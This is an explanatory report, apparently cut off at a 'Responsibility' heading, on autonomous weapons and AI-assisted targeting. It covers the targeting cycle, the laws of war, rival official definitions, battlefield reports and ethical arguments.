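# Autonomous weapons and human judgement: how defence establishments describe the risks

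## How a decision to use force is made, and where machines enter it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Older, simple examples include landmines and the rapid-fire guns that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer examples include some loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves in striking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, found in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and with an operator watching who can call off an attack. It also found that militaries are moving away from these practices by using the weapons against more kinds of targets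 and in more places.

Defence ministries generally accept that people remain accountable for what a weapon does. They disagree about how much a person must know, decide and be able to stop, and they variously call this requirement judgement, control or oversight. Knowing how an attack comes about helps explain why the choice of word matters.

### One air strike, step by step

The targeting cycle is the armed forces' term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of the attack. For the American version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lists six steps for a target that turns up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned targets go through the same steps, but for these the staff are mostly confirming earlier decisions. By this point a commander has set priorities and told subordinates how much risk is tolerable.

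Suppose a lorry-mounted missile launcher leaves its shelter during an air campaign, and the attackers are using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

Someone first has to find the launcher, but drones and satellites collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, reports that the American command for the Middle East was feeding Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible launcher on the analyst's screen. The analyst decides whether the box holds anything of interest. The staff may then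 pursue the object, keep looking, hand it to the planners for later, or put it on the no-strike list.

To fix the target, they confirm what and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Maven puts the video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. A person still has to judge whether the lorry is a launcher.

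Tracking means keeping sensors on the launcher. If the sensors lose it, the staff have to fix its position again and perhaps find it again, so somebody must decide which drone to take away from another task. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can help here by picking out patterns across thousands of detections, according to a former Maven technology chief whom CSIS cites.

Most of the decisions are made in the step that the doctrine calls "target". Operations staff check that attacking the launcher would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire). They estimate the damage to the surroundings and match a weapon to the target, and someone with the authority approves the strike. Software now does much of the preparation. Maven ranks the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel,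 and in the 2026 war with Iran it also proposed munitions and attack routes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The approving officer may have very little time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a recommendation that arrives at 02:47 from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and sixteen hours of the ally's intelligence work behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article names no operation, so the scene is better evidence of what officers worry about than of how often they face it.

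In the engage step, a crew receives the order and keeps checking the target's identity until the weapon strikes, in case something has changed. Software can also deliver the order. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, relays an example that Palantir gave the defence publisher Janes in May 2026, in which a message goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. Afterwards the staff assess the damage, often through the same interface, and decide whether to recommend a second attack.

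In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs described the target and engage steps as heavy in labour and decisions, and the other steps as heavy in sensors. Software was first used in the sensor-heavy steps and has since moved into the middle of the process, with a large gain in output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the output of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Both figures come from CSIS and measure throughput; they do not show how closely anyone looked at each target.

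A person using an autonomous weapon still chooses the type of target, the area and the length of the search, but does so before launch. The weapon's sensors then compare what they detect with a target profile, and a match triggers the attack. The profile is a stored description, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

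### The rules for each attack, and the review before it

Whatever prepared the strike, the people who order it have to satisfy three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A tank is always a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry is one only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike such lorries runs a high risk of hitting similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

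Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a launcher parked beside a full block of flats may justify some risk to the residents, but not unlimited risk, so the commander has to weigh the military advantage against the danger to them.

The rule of precautions requires feasible care to spare civilians. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, bases it on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In the example, a commander who can wait ten minutes lets the launcher leave the village before attacking. What is feasible depends on circumstances, including the time available, which faster targeting can shorten. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the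 Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chose a faster, AI-enabled method cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping the checks. That seems right for a planned offensive, but it applies less well to a crew with a missile coming at them.

All three rules require a judgement about a particular place and moment, which the user of an autonomous weapon must make in advance. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation, would comply with the rules, and that this is possible only with tight limits on targets and surroundings. American officials start from the same law but hold that it already demands human judgement where it matters, and that no fixed standard could suit every weapon and mission, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

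States must also check a weapon's legality before it reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges each member to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* explains that this duty covers anything a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Few states appear to comply. The ICRC (2016) put the number known to run their own reviews at between 15 and 20, when 174 had ratified the Protocol. The United States has never joined the Protocol but has had a formal review procedure since 1974.

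This procedure is poorly suited to software, which can change after the lawyers have approved it. Scholars are still debating whether a state must review a targeting tool again when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model inside it. If so, tools from a supplier that issues frequent updates would need near-continuous review.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these weapons usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as in the launcher strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is a ship's defensive gun under supervision. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the weapon is active, as with a mine.

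Sources sometimes put the same weapon in different categories. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry on autonomous weapons, classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out of the loop, on the ground that a person monitors and reacts much more slowly than the machine. The ICRC describes defensive guns of the Phalanx type as human-supervised. The operator can switch these weapons off, and the disagreement is over whether that ability counts as supervision if it will usually be used too late. Sources also define "semi-autonomous" differently. *Warfare* uses it for weapons with a human on the loop, while in US policy it means a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

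The scheme also does not measure the quality of a decision, because an officer is in the loop whether they have ninety seconds or a day to decide.

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treats such systems and autonomous weapons as separate concerns. Human Rights Watch counts Israel's Harpy and Russia's Lancet, both loitering munitions, as autonomous weapons. It lists Israel's Lavender separately, as a system that draws inferences from data to classify people or objects. The distinction matters in diplomacy because the treaty the ICRC wants would cover only autonomous weapons. In practice, though, if an officer approves every proposal without the time or information to test it, the software has in effect chosen the target. Human Rights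 Watch wants a moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting decisions until states have safeguards against this.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link. A weapon that can finish the attack by itself does not need the link. Of all the military reasons for autonomy, this is the strongest one for taking people out of the loop, because an operator can neither approve nor veto an attack over a jammed link. The ICRC points out that an opponent can still interfere with such a weapon by hacking its software or feeding its sensors false signals.

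Speed is the reason officials give most readily for using machines in these decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. British forces tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its backers presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, and they might be sunk if a human had to approve every shot, whereas an attacking force can more often set its own pace.

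Autonomy also lets a force fly more drones than it has pilots, because one operator can direct a group. China and Russia have both publicly demonstrated swarming concepts. As the group grows, the operator can give less attention to each drone's target.

Commanders also want fewer of their own people in danger. Remote control already takes the pilot out of the aircraft, and autonomy frees the operator from having to stay within radio range. Some advocates have even claimed that machines would fight better. "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid," said Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command in 2005, in remarks that *Warfare* quotes.

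### Dates, 2012 to 2026

- November 2012: The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons.
- 2017: The Pentagon founds Project Maven.
- 2017: Government experts begin formal talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus.
- 2019: The Geneva group adopts eleven guiding principles, which the Lieber Institute notes the United States helped to draft.
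- October 2021: NATO adopts principles for the responsible use of AI in defence.
- January 2023: The Pentagon updates Directive 3000.09.
- October 2023: The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president ask states to conclude a treaty by 2026, in an appeal carried by Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).
- December 2023: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons, to which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* responds.
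- February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to drop the AI company Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use.
- February 2026: The US-led air campaign against Iran begins, with Maven in use.
- March 2026: More than 70 states back a binding standard of human control, or of human judgement and control, in Geneva; the United States refuses the term "human control".
- August 2026: The UN and the ICRC renew their call, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).
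- November 2026: CCW members agree to work on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

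## What counts as an autonomous weapon

The same gun or drone can be an autonomous weapon under one official definition and an ordinary weapon under another. Most definitions start with a machine that selects and attacks targets without a person's help. They differ over what counts as "selecting" a target and whether the machine must also be able to kill, learn, or keep going when someone tries to stop it.

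### The official definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The system does not have to be lethal or use AI. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber tools.

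The same directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. "All tanks of this model" does not qualify, so a weapon that searches an area for tanks of that model is autonomous. Many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous ones do not.

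The ICRC's wording is close to the American one but has no list of exclusions. It covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention, as the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In 2015 the ICRC explained that "select" meant to search for or detect a target, identify it and track it.

Britain once defined autonomous systems much more narrowly. In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. Such a system would perceive its surroundings and decide for itself how to achieve what its commander wanted. The note classed a machine that followed programmed rules as automated, however complicated the rules. No weapon in service in 2011 came close to meeting this definition of autonomy,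 so Britain could discuss autonomous weapons as something for the future.

China took a different route to a similar result. In a 2018 paper for the CCW it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
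- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China said that "unacceptable" systems have these characteristics, while "acceptable" ones can be suspended by people at any time. Few commanders would want a weapon they could neither aim nor stop, so a ban limited to the Chinese list would rule out very few weapons that armed forces want.

The CCW's group of governmental experts adopted the newest description by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026, after about two years of drafts from its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, gives the wording. The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", in an engagement of a kind "that results in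 loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Under one sub-paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people decide in advance what types of target it will look for, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Before the adoption, the chair put the experts' understanding of this on record, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. A specific group means one that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is autonomous. The chair also recorded that the test is what a system can do. The experts had considered but not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function.

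States gave up little by agreeing to this description. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that it leaves later definitions open. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that China, whose own list is much narrower, welcomed the report at a meeting the following week.

How broad a definition a government or organisation will accept depends on the rules it expects to be attached to it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), finished less than two weeks before the adoption, called the draft description "workable and principled". The ICRC could support broad wording because it does not want to ban everything the wording covers. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted the rest limited to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.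 A state that expects everything within the definition to be banned has good reason to keep it narrow.

### When a machine selects

Officials disagree about which step counts as selecting a target. For example, a drone's camera might pick up a warm shape, and its software might label the shape a lorry, compare it with two other lorries nearby and send the drone into it. Selection could mean detecting the shape, classifying it as a lorry or choosing it over the other two.

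Britain argued in 2018 that detecting targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. It said that a gun like Phalanx detects targets that fit the parameters its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. The American directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. But under the Pentagon's rules a weapon can find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator decides which ones to attack. The ICRC's 2015 explanation of target selection included every step from the search onwards.

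The Geneva experts spent much of their time on whether to list "identify" separately from "select". In 2019 they referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". The chair cut "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already involves identifying it. That September, the word was one of the most debated issues of the session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' newsletter. The December draft, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), restored the word, which remained in the adopted text.

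Some delegations feared that the definition would be too narrow, and others that it would be too broad. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets entirely by itself to count as autonomous, a state could give a person a small part in identifying targets and claim that the definition does not cover the weapon. Delegations on the other side held that identifying and selecting are distinct phases of targeting, and worried that the shorter wording would blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons the group had never meant to discuss.

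They were also using the word in different senses. Sari counts five in the Geneva record. To identify can mean:

- to detect that something is there;
- to confirm that an object is the very one the attacker picked out;
- to match an object against a stored profile;
- to draw up that profile before launch;
- to establish that an object is a lawful target.

A person always draws up the target profile, even for the most independent weapon, so identification can never be wholly automatic. Sari finds that selection cannot be wholly automatic either. In NATO's version of the targeting cycle, each stage narrows the set of possible targets, from the politicians who approve types of target to the crew that confirms the object just before firing. An autonomous weapon carries out some of the last stages, using the results of the earlier ones.

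Sari therefore proposes asking who or what settles on the particular object, instead of arguing about verbs. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, uses the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Before launch, a commander can establish that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but nobody can establish that the object a sensor later detects will be a launcher and not an ice-cream van. If the weapon makes that determination, it has selected the target.

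This test works better than the alternatives. Detection alone is not enough, since an ordinary radar detects objects without attacking them. Choosing between candidates seems closer to the everyday meaning of "select", but it gives odd results. A weapon that finds a single matching object has nothing to choose between, even though no person picked that object. A missile that ranks six tanks an operator has already marked does choose, but the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. The Geneva experts kept the third verb, against Sari's advice, but the line in their sub-paragraph falls in the same place as in this test.

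### The definitions applied to hard cases

Some entries in the table follow what officials have said about the weapon. The others come from applying the wording of each definition, and a government could dispute them.

| Weapon | United States, 2023 | ICRC | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 | Geneva text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, excluded by name | Yes, on the wording | No | No, it does not learn | Probably not; another protocol covers mines |
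| Phalanx or C-RAM gun | Yes, operator-supervised | Yes | No | No, the crew can stop it | Yes, if it is capable of killing |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | No, it attacks only radars and does not learn | Yes, if it is capable of killing |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | No, semi-autonomous | No | No | No | No |
| Drone jammed after its operator has picked the target | No, semi-autonomous | No | No | No | No |
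| Drone jammed before that, which then searches by itself | Yes | Yes | No | No, it does not learn | Yes, if it is capable of killing |

Landmines are hard to classify because they are so simple. A mine goes off without human intervention, but it does not compare what it detects with a target profile. Sari treats mines as weapons that merely react, and most delegations in Geneva leave them to the CCW's existing protocol on mines. But mines are triggered in much the same way as the systems the ICRC wants to ban. Its proposed prohibition covers systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and the protocol describes a mine in almost the same terms. A mine also meets more of China's five criteria than most modern drones do, because it kills, operates without human control, is hard to call off and does not distinguish between victims.

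The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Once switched on, it searches the sky, detects and tracks objects, determines which are threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit. C-RAM systems work similarly on land, shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs before they reach a base. Such guns are autonomous weapons under the American definition, though officers have trusted them for decades.

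The Geneva requirement of "loss of life" may still cover weapons that normally shoot at objects with nobody inside. During the drafting, Israel welcomed a reference to lethal force as suited to a text about lethal weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. But the chair's recorded understanding weighs against exempting these weapons. If the test is a weapon's capability rather than its purpose, a gun built to stop missiles is covered as long as it could also kill the crew of an aircraft.

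Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the clearest example of what separates autonomous weapons from others. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, Harpy breaks off the attack. People decided that hostile radars were lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but Harpy selects the individual radar and attacks it.

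An American HARM missile also homes in on radar emissions, but its crew normally fires it at a radar they have already identified. It differs from Harpy in how much the attackers know at launch. If a crew fires a homing missile into a wide area to strike any radar of a given type, the missile starts to resemble Harpy.

Under the Pentagon's definition, a "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets in its view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how the crew means to use the missile, which nobody can learn by taking it apart and an arms inspector could seldom check.

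Whether a jammed drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on when it loses its link to the operator. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could lose contact and keep chasing a target the operator had already selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course without a signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes both as cases in which people made the final choice of target. If the link fails before the operator has chosen a target and the drone searches for one itself, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even though the hardware may be identical.

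### Reports from the battlefield

For most of the Geneva talks, delegates could treat an autonomous attack on people as hypothetical. Several reports have since suggested that such attacks may have happened, though none establishes what the machine did.

The most cited example comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, had pursued retreating forces the year before. The panel described a "fire, forget and find" capability, which needed no data link between operator and weapon. STM disputes that its drone acted autonomously, and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. The panel described what the drones could do more clearly than how any particular decision to attack was made. Ukrainian intelligence later described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, reportedly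 able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. That account comes from Russia's enemy, though Ukraine has had chances to examine Russian drones that came down on its territory.

In June 2026 a claim emerged from the Ukrainian side that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers. At a Ukrainian embassy press event in London, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a battlefield test to a reporter, according to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The interview led to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which reported that the drones had been set to destroy anything in a given area.

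Kokhanovskyy said that ten AI-controlled quadcopters took part in the test, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), they flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

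Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, says the drones had no live video link in the last phase. Their users learned the outcome from later reconnaissance, which found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed lorry. If so, nobody watched the drones pick their targets. They may have recognised the soldiers as people, or may have aimed at the lorry and killed men standing beside it. The story is plausible given what other drones could do by 2024, but it rests on one man's word, and a manufacturer has a commercial interest in being first.

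If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones met the definitions of an autonomous weapon used by the Pentagon, the ICRC and the Geneva experts, because their users specified an area and left the software to choose the targets. The ICRC's proposed ban would also cover them if the software was looking for people. Britain's 2011 doctrine would exclude them, since a drone that follows a stored program does not understand intent. China's list would also exclude them, unless they could learn. A definition that excludes drones sent to kill whatever they find is of little use for regulating such weapons.

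### Whether the American definitions need changing

In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Just Security argues that the three American categories (autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous) are sound but need clearer boundaries. It says that people use them interchangeably with terms such as "lethal autonomous weapons" and "agentic warfare", and that contractors describe their products in whatever terms will help them win contracts.

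The phrase "specific target group" creates one borderline case. A brigade might send a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, only for the tanks to scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The commander selected a particular formation, as the directive requires, but the drones now have to search the area and work out which tanks belonged to it. If they hit the wrong ones, it is unclear who is responsible. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be. By Sari's test, the swarm becomes autonomous as soon as it starts searching, because no person has selected the individual tanks it will find.

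Weapons are also hard to classify when they can do more than their users let them do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly fly entire missions on their own, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to attack. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to attack only targets an operator has chosen. The Altius seems to fit both descriptions, and a change in its settings or orders could quickly move it from one category to the other.

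The definitions are arguably much broader than most people who use them realise. The American definition requires neither AI nor a human target, and it covers non-lethal force as well, whereas people who hear "autonomous weapon" tend to picture an AI system that hunts people. By the Pentagon's own definition, the United States already has autonomous weapons, because Phalanx has been at sea for more than four decades. Banning everything in the category would take away a warship's last defence against missiles. Objections based on the unpredictability of machine learning also do not apply to a weapon that matches radar signals against a fixed list.

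The two arguments are compatible. A broad category does little harm if the rules treat a gun that shoots at missiles differently from a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers, as the ICRC proposes. The category's unclear boundaries are the more urgent problem, because armed forces will field borderline weapons.

Networks may be harder to fit into the definitions than any single drone. One sensor may spot a candidate target, software elsewhere may check it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire. The combination may change from one attack to the next. Earlier Geneva drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon could work without. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. In den Bosch told delegates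 that it means the same thing, but Sari doubts this. If anything that can supply data for an autonomous attack counts as part of the weapon, states may have to conduct weapons reviews of sensors and analysis software that they did not buy as weapons.

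## The arguments for and against letting a machine decide to kill

Calling a weapon autonomous does not show that it is wrong to use. The hardest case is a weapon that selects people as targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in addition to the soldiers reportedly killed near Bakhmut.

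Some objections to autonomous weapons are consequentialist. Critics expect the weapons to cause more wrongful deaths than soldiers would, an objection that would no longer apply if the machines became accurate enough. Other objections are deontological, meaning that critics think using these weapons is wrong in itself, however few mistakes the weapons make. Many critics hold both views, but evidence about accuracy is relevant only to the first.

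### Judgement

1. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on what people intend, and on how civilian harm compares with military advantage.
2. Machines cannot assess either of these, and people can.
3. Nobody should leave a decision to something that cannot assess what it depends on.
4. So people must decide on each attack wherever intentions or civilian lives are at stake.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on his time leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. He argues that a child crouching by the roadside in a city at war might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify.

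Kevin Jon Heller, who teaches international law in Copenhagen, thinks that critics greatly exaggerate how often the law depends on intentions. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that soldiers in uniform are lawful targets even when they are asleep, regardless of their intentions. He argues that spotting a surrender, like spotting a uniform, is a matter of recognising objects. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo replies that someone still has to evaluate the context. She notes that many states admit they have difficulty training systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

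Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother shouting at her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks a machine could learn to tell toy guns from real ones, and might understand the mother's language when the soldier did not. But he concedes that if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing.

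He concedes more on proportionality. Armed forces have methods for estimating civilian harm, and programmers could build these into a weapon. But no formula can determine whether destroying one tank and its four soldiers is worth the loss of vital civilian infrastructure. Heller answers that human commanders have no formula either, and that civilians can walk into the target area during the fifteen minutes a cruise missile may spend in flight. That is a fair point about how well people weigh these things, but the machine has not weighed them at all.

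Heller mainly attacks the idea that people will use the judgement they have. He retells the toy-gun story with a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has just seen a friend die and meets two fifteen-year-olds in the middle of a battle. Psychological research suggests that this soldier could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger, or pull the trigger by reflex.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They traced two of his figures for the accuracy of machine recognition, and neither is much of a guide to how machines would perform on a battlefield. One, 94.78 per cent, came from a company whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods. The other, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a scanner meant to find concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

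The premise about leaving decisions to machines also has a gap, because a commander can judge the situation before launch. That can be enough for a submarine hunt in an empty stretch of sea, but seldom for an attack in a street, where the situation will change after launch.

Ramos and Heller disagree less than they seem to. In 2023 Heller expected machines' accuracy to give them an advantage even in close urban fighting, but in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) he thought machines might need decades to match soldiers there, and might never do so. Both accept autonomy in some air and sea combat.

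The mistake that gave Ramos's article its title poses a problem for both sides of the argument. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

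Human judgement did not prevent this, even in an experienced unit with air support and good communications. But a machine with the same information would probably have fired too, since every input supported firing. Ramos had no warning that something did not fit. He says that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The case supports giving commanders better software but does little to support replacing them with it. It gives stronger support to Ramos's argument about responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his.

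### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, believed that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. He wanted a person to decide afresh every time. His argument, which Heller quotes at length, comes to this:

1. Whoever decides that a particular person will die must be able to grasp what a life is.
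2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks out a person, the machine makes the decision.
4. So using the weapon wrongs the victim, even if the victim is a lawful target.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly say that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim, whether soldier or civilian, to a data point.

Much ordinary killing in war would fail the test in the first premise. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet do not consider the people below individually. Artillery crews fire at positions picked out by radar, and the United States has used drones for "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour looked like that of militants but whose names nobody knew. Heller asks why a machine's victims are any more dehumanised than people killed in these ways.

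In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) based his case against autonomous weapons on the respect that fighters owe their enemies. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Schwarz and Renic defend the contrast, arguing that soldiers who fire at a suspected position without knowing who is there still understand that they may be killing people, and can answer for it.

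Few people claim that today's weapons understand what a life is. Heller does not rule out that machines will one day have common sense or something like compassion. But even a very intelligent machine could have no idea what it is to die, and part of Heyns's objection was that machines are not mortal.

The premise that the machine makes the decision is easier to attack. In Heller's view, a weapon only carries out rules that people wrote, so the decision to kill is made by the people who chose the rules and launched the weapon, and they know what a life is. Even Sparrow has granted that one could see the robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill someone, without knowing whom. Schwarz and Renic answer that setting up a system whose targets nobody can know beforehand differs from deciding in the moment.

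They are right that there is a difference, but bomber crews do not choose their individual victims either. The length of time during which nobody can show mercy seems more important. Once an autonomous weapon is searching without supervision, nobody can notice that the person it has found is wounded, or is a boy, and hold fire. The same is true of a bomb for the minute or so it takes to fall, but it may be true of a loitering munition for hours.

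If all of its premises are true, the argument forbids autonomous weapons even if they would save lives. Heller considers this the argument's deepest problem, but some of its supporters accept this implication. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus has written that one could oppose a robot that complied perfectly with the laws of war. Sparrow is less strict, and admits that there would be a "strong consequentialist case" for weapons that killed fewer non-combatants than troops do.

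The victims' preferences are also uncertain. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people find the prospect of being killed by drones especially distressing. But those drones had human pilots, and someone on the ground could hardly tell whether a person or a program had fired the missile. Other writers suggest that some people would rather face a machine than a human who might hate them for their race or religion.

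The argument depends on moral premises that no test could confirm or refute, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares mainly about how many people die. It also applies only to weapons that attack people, which fits the ICRC's proposal to ban those weapons and restrict the rest.

### Responsibility

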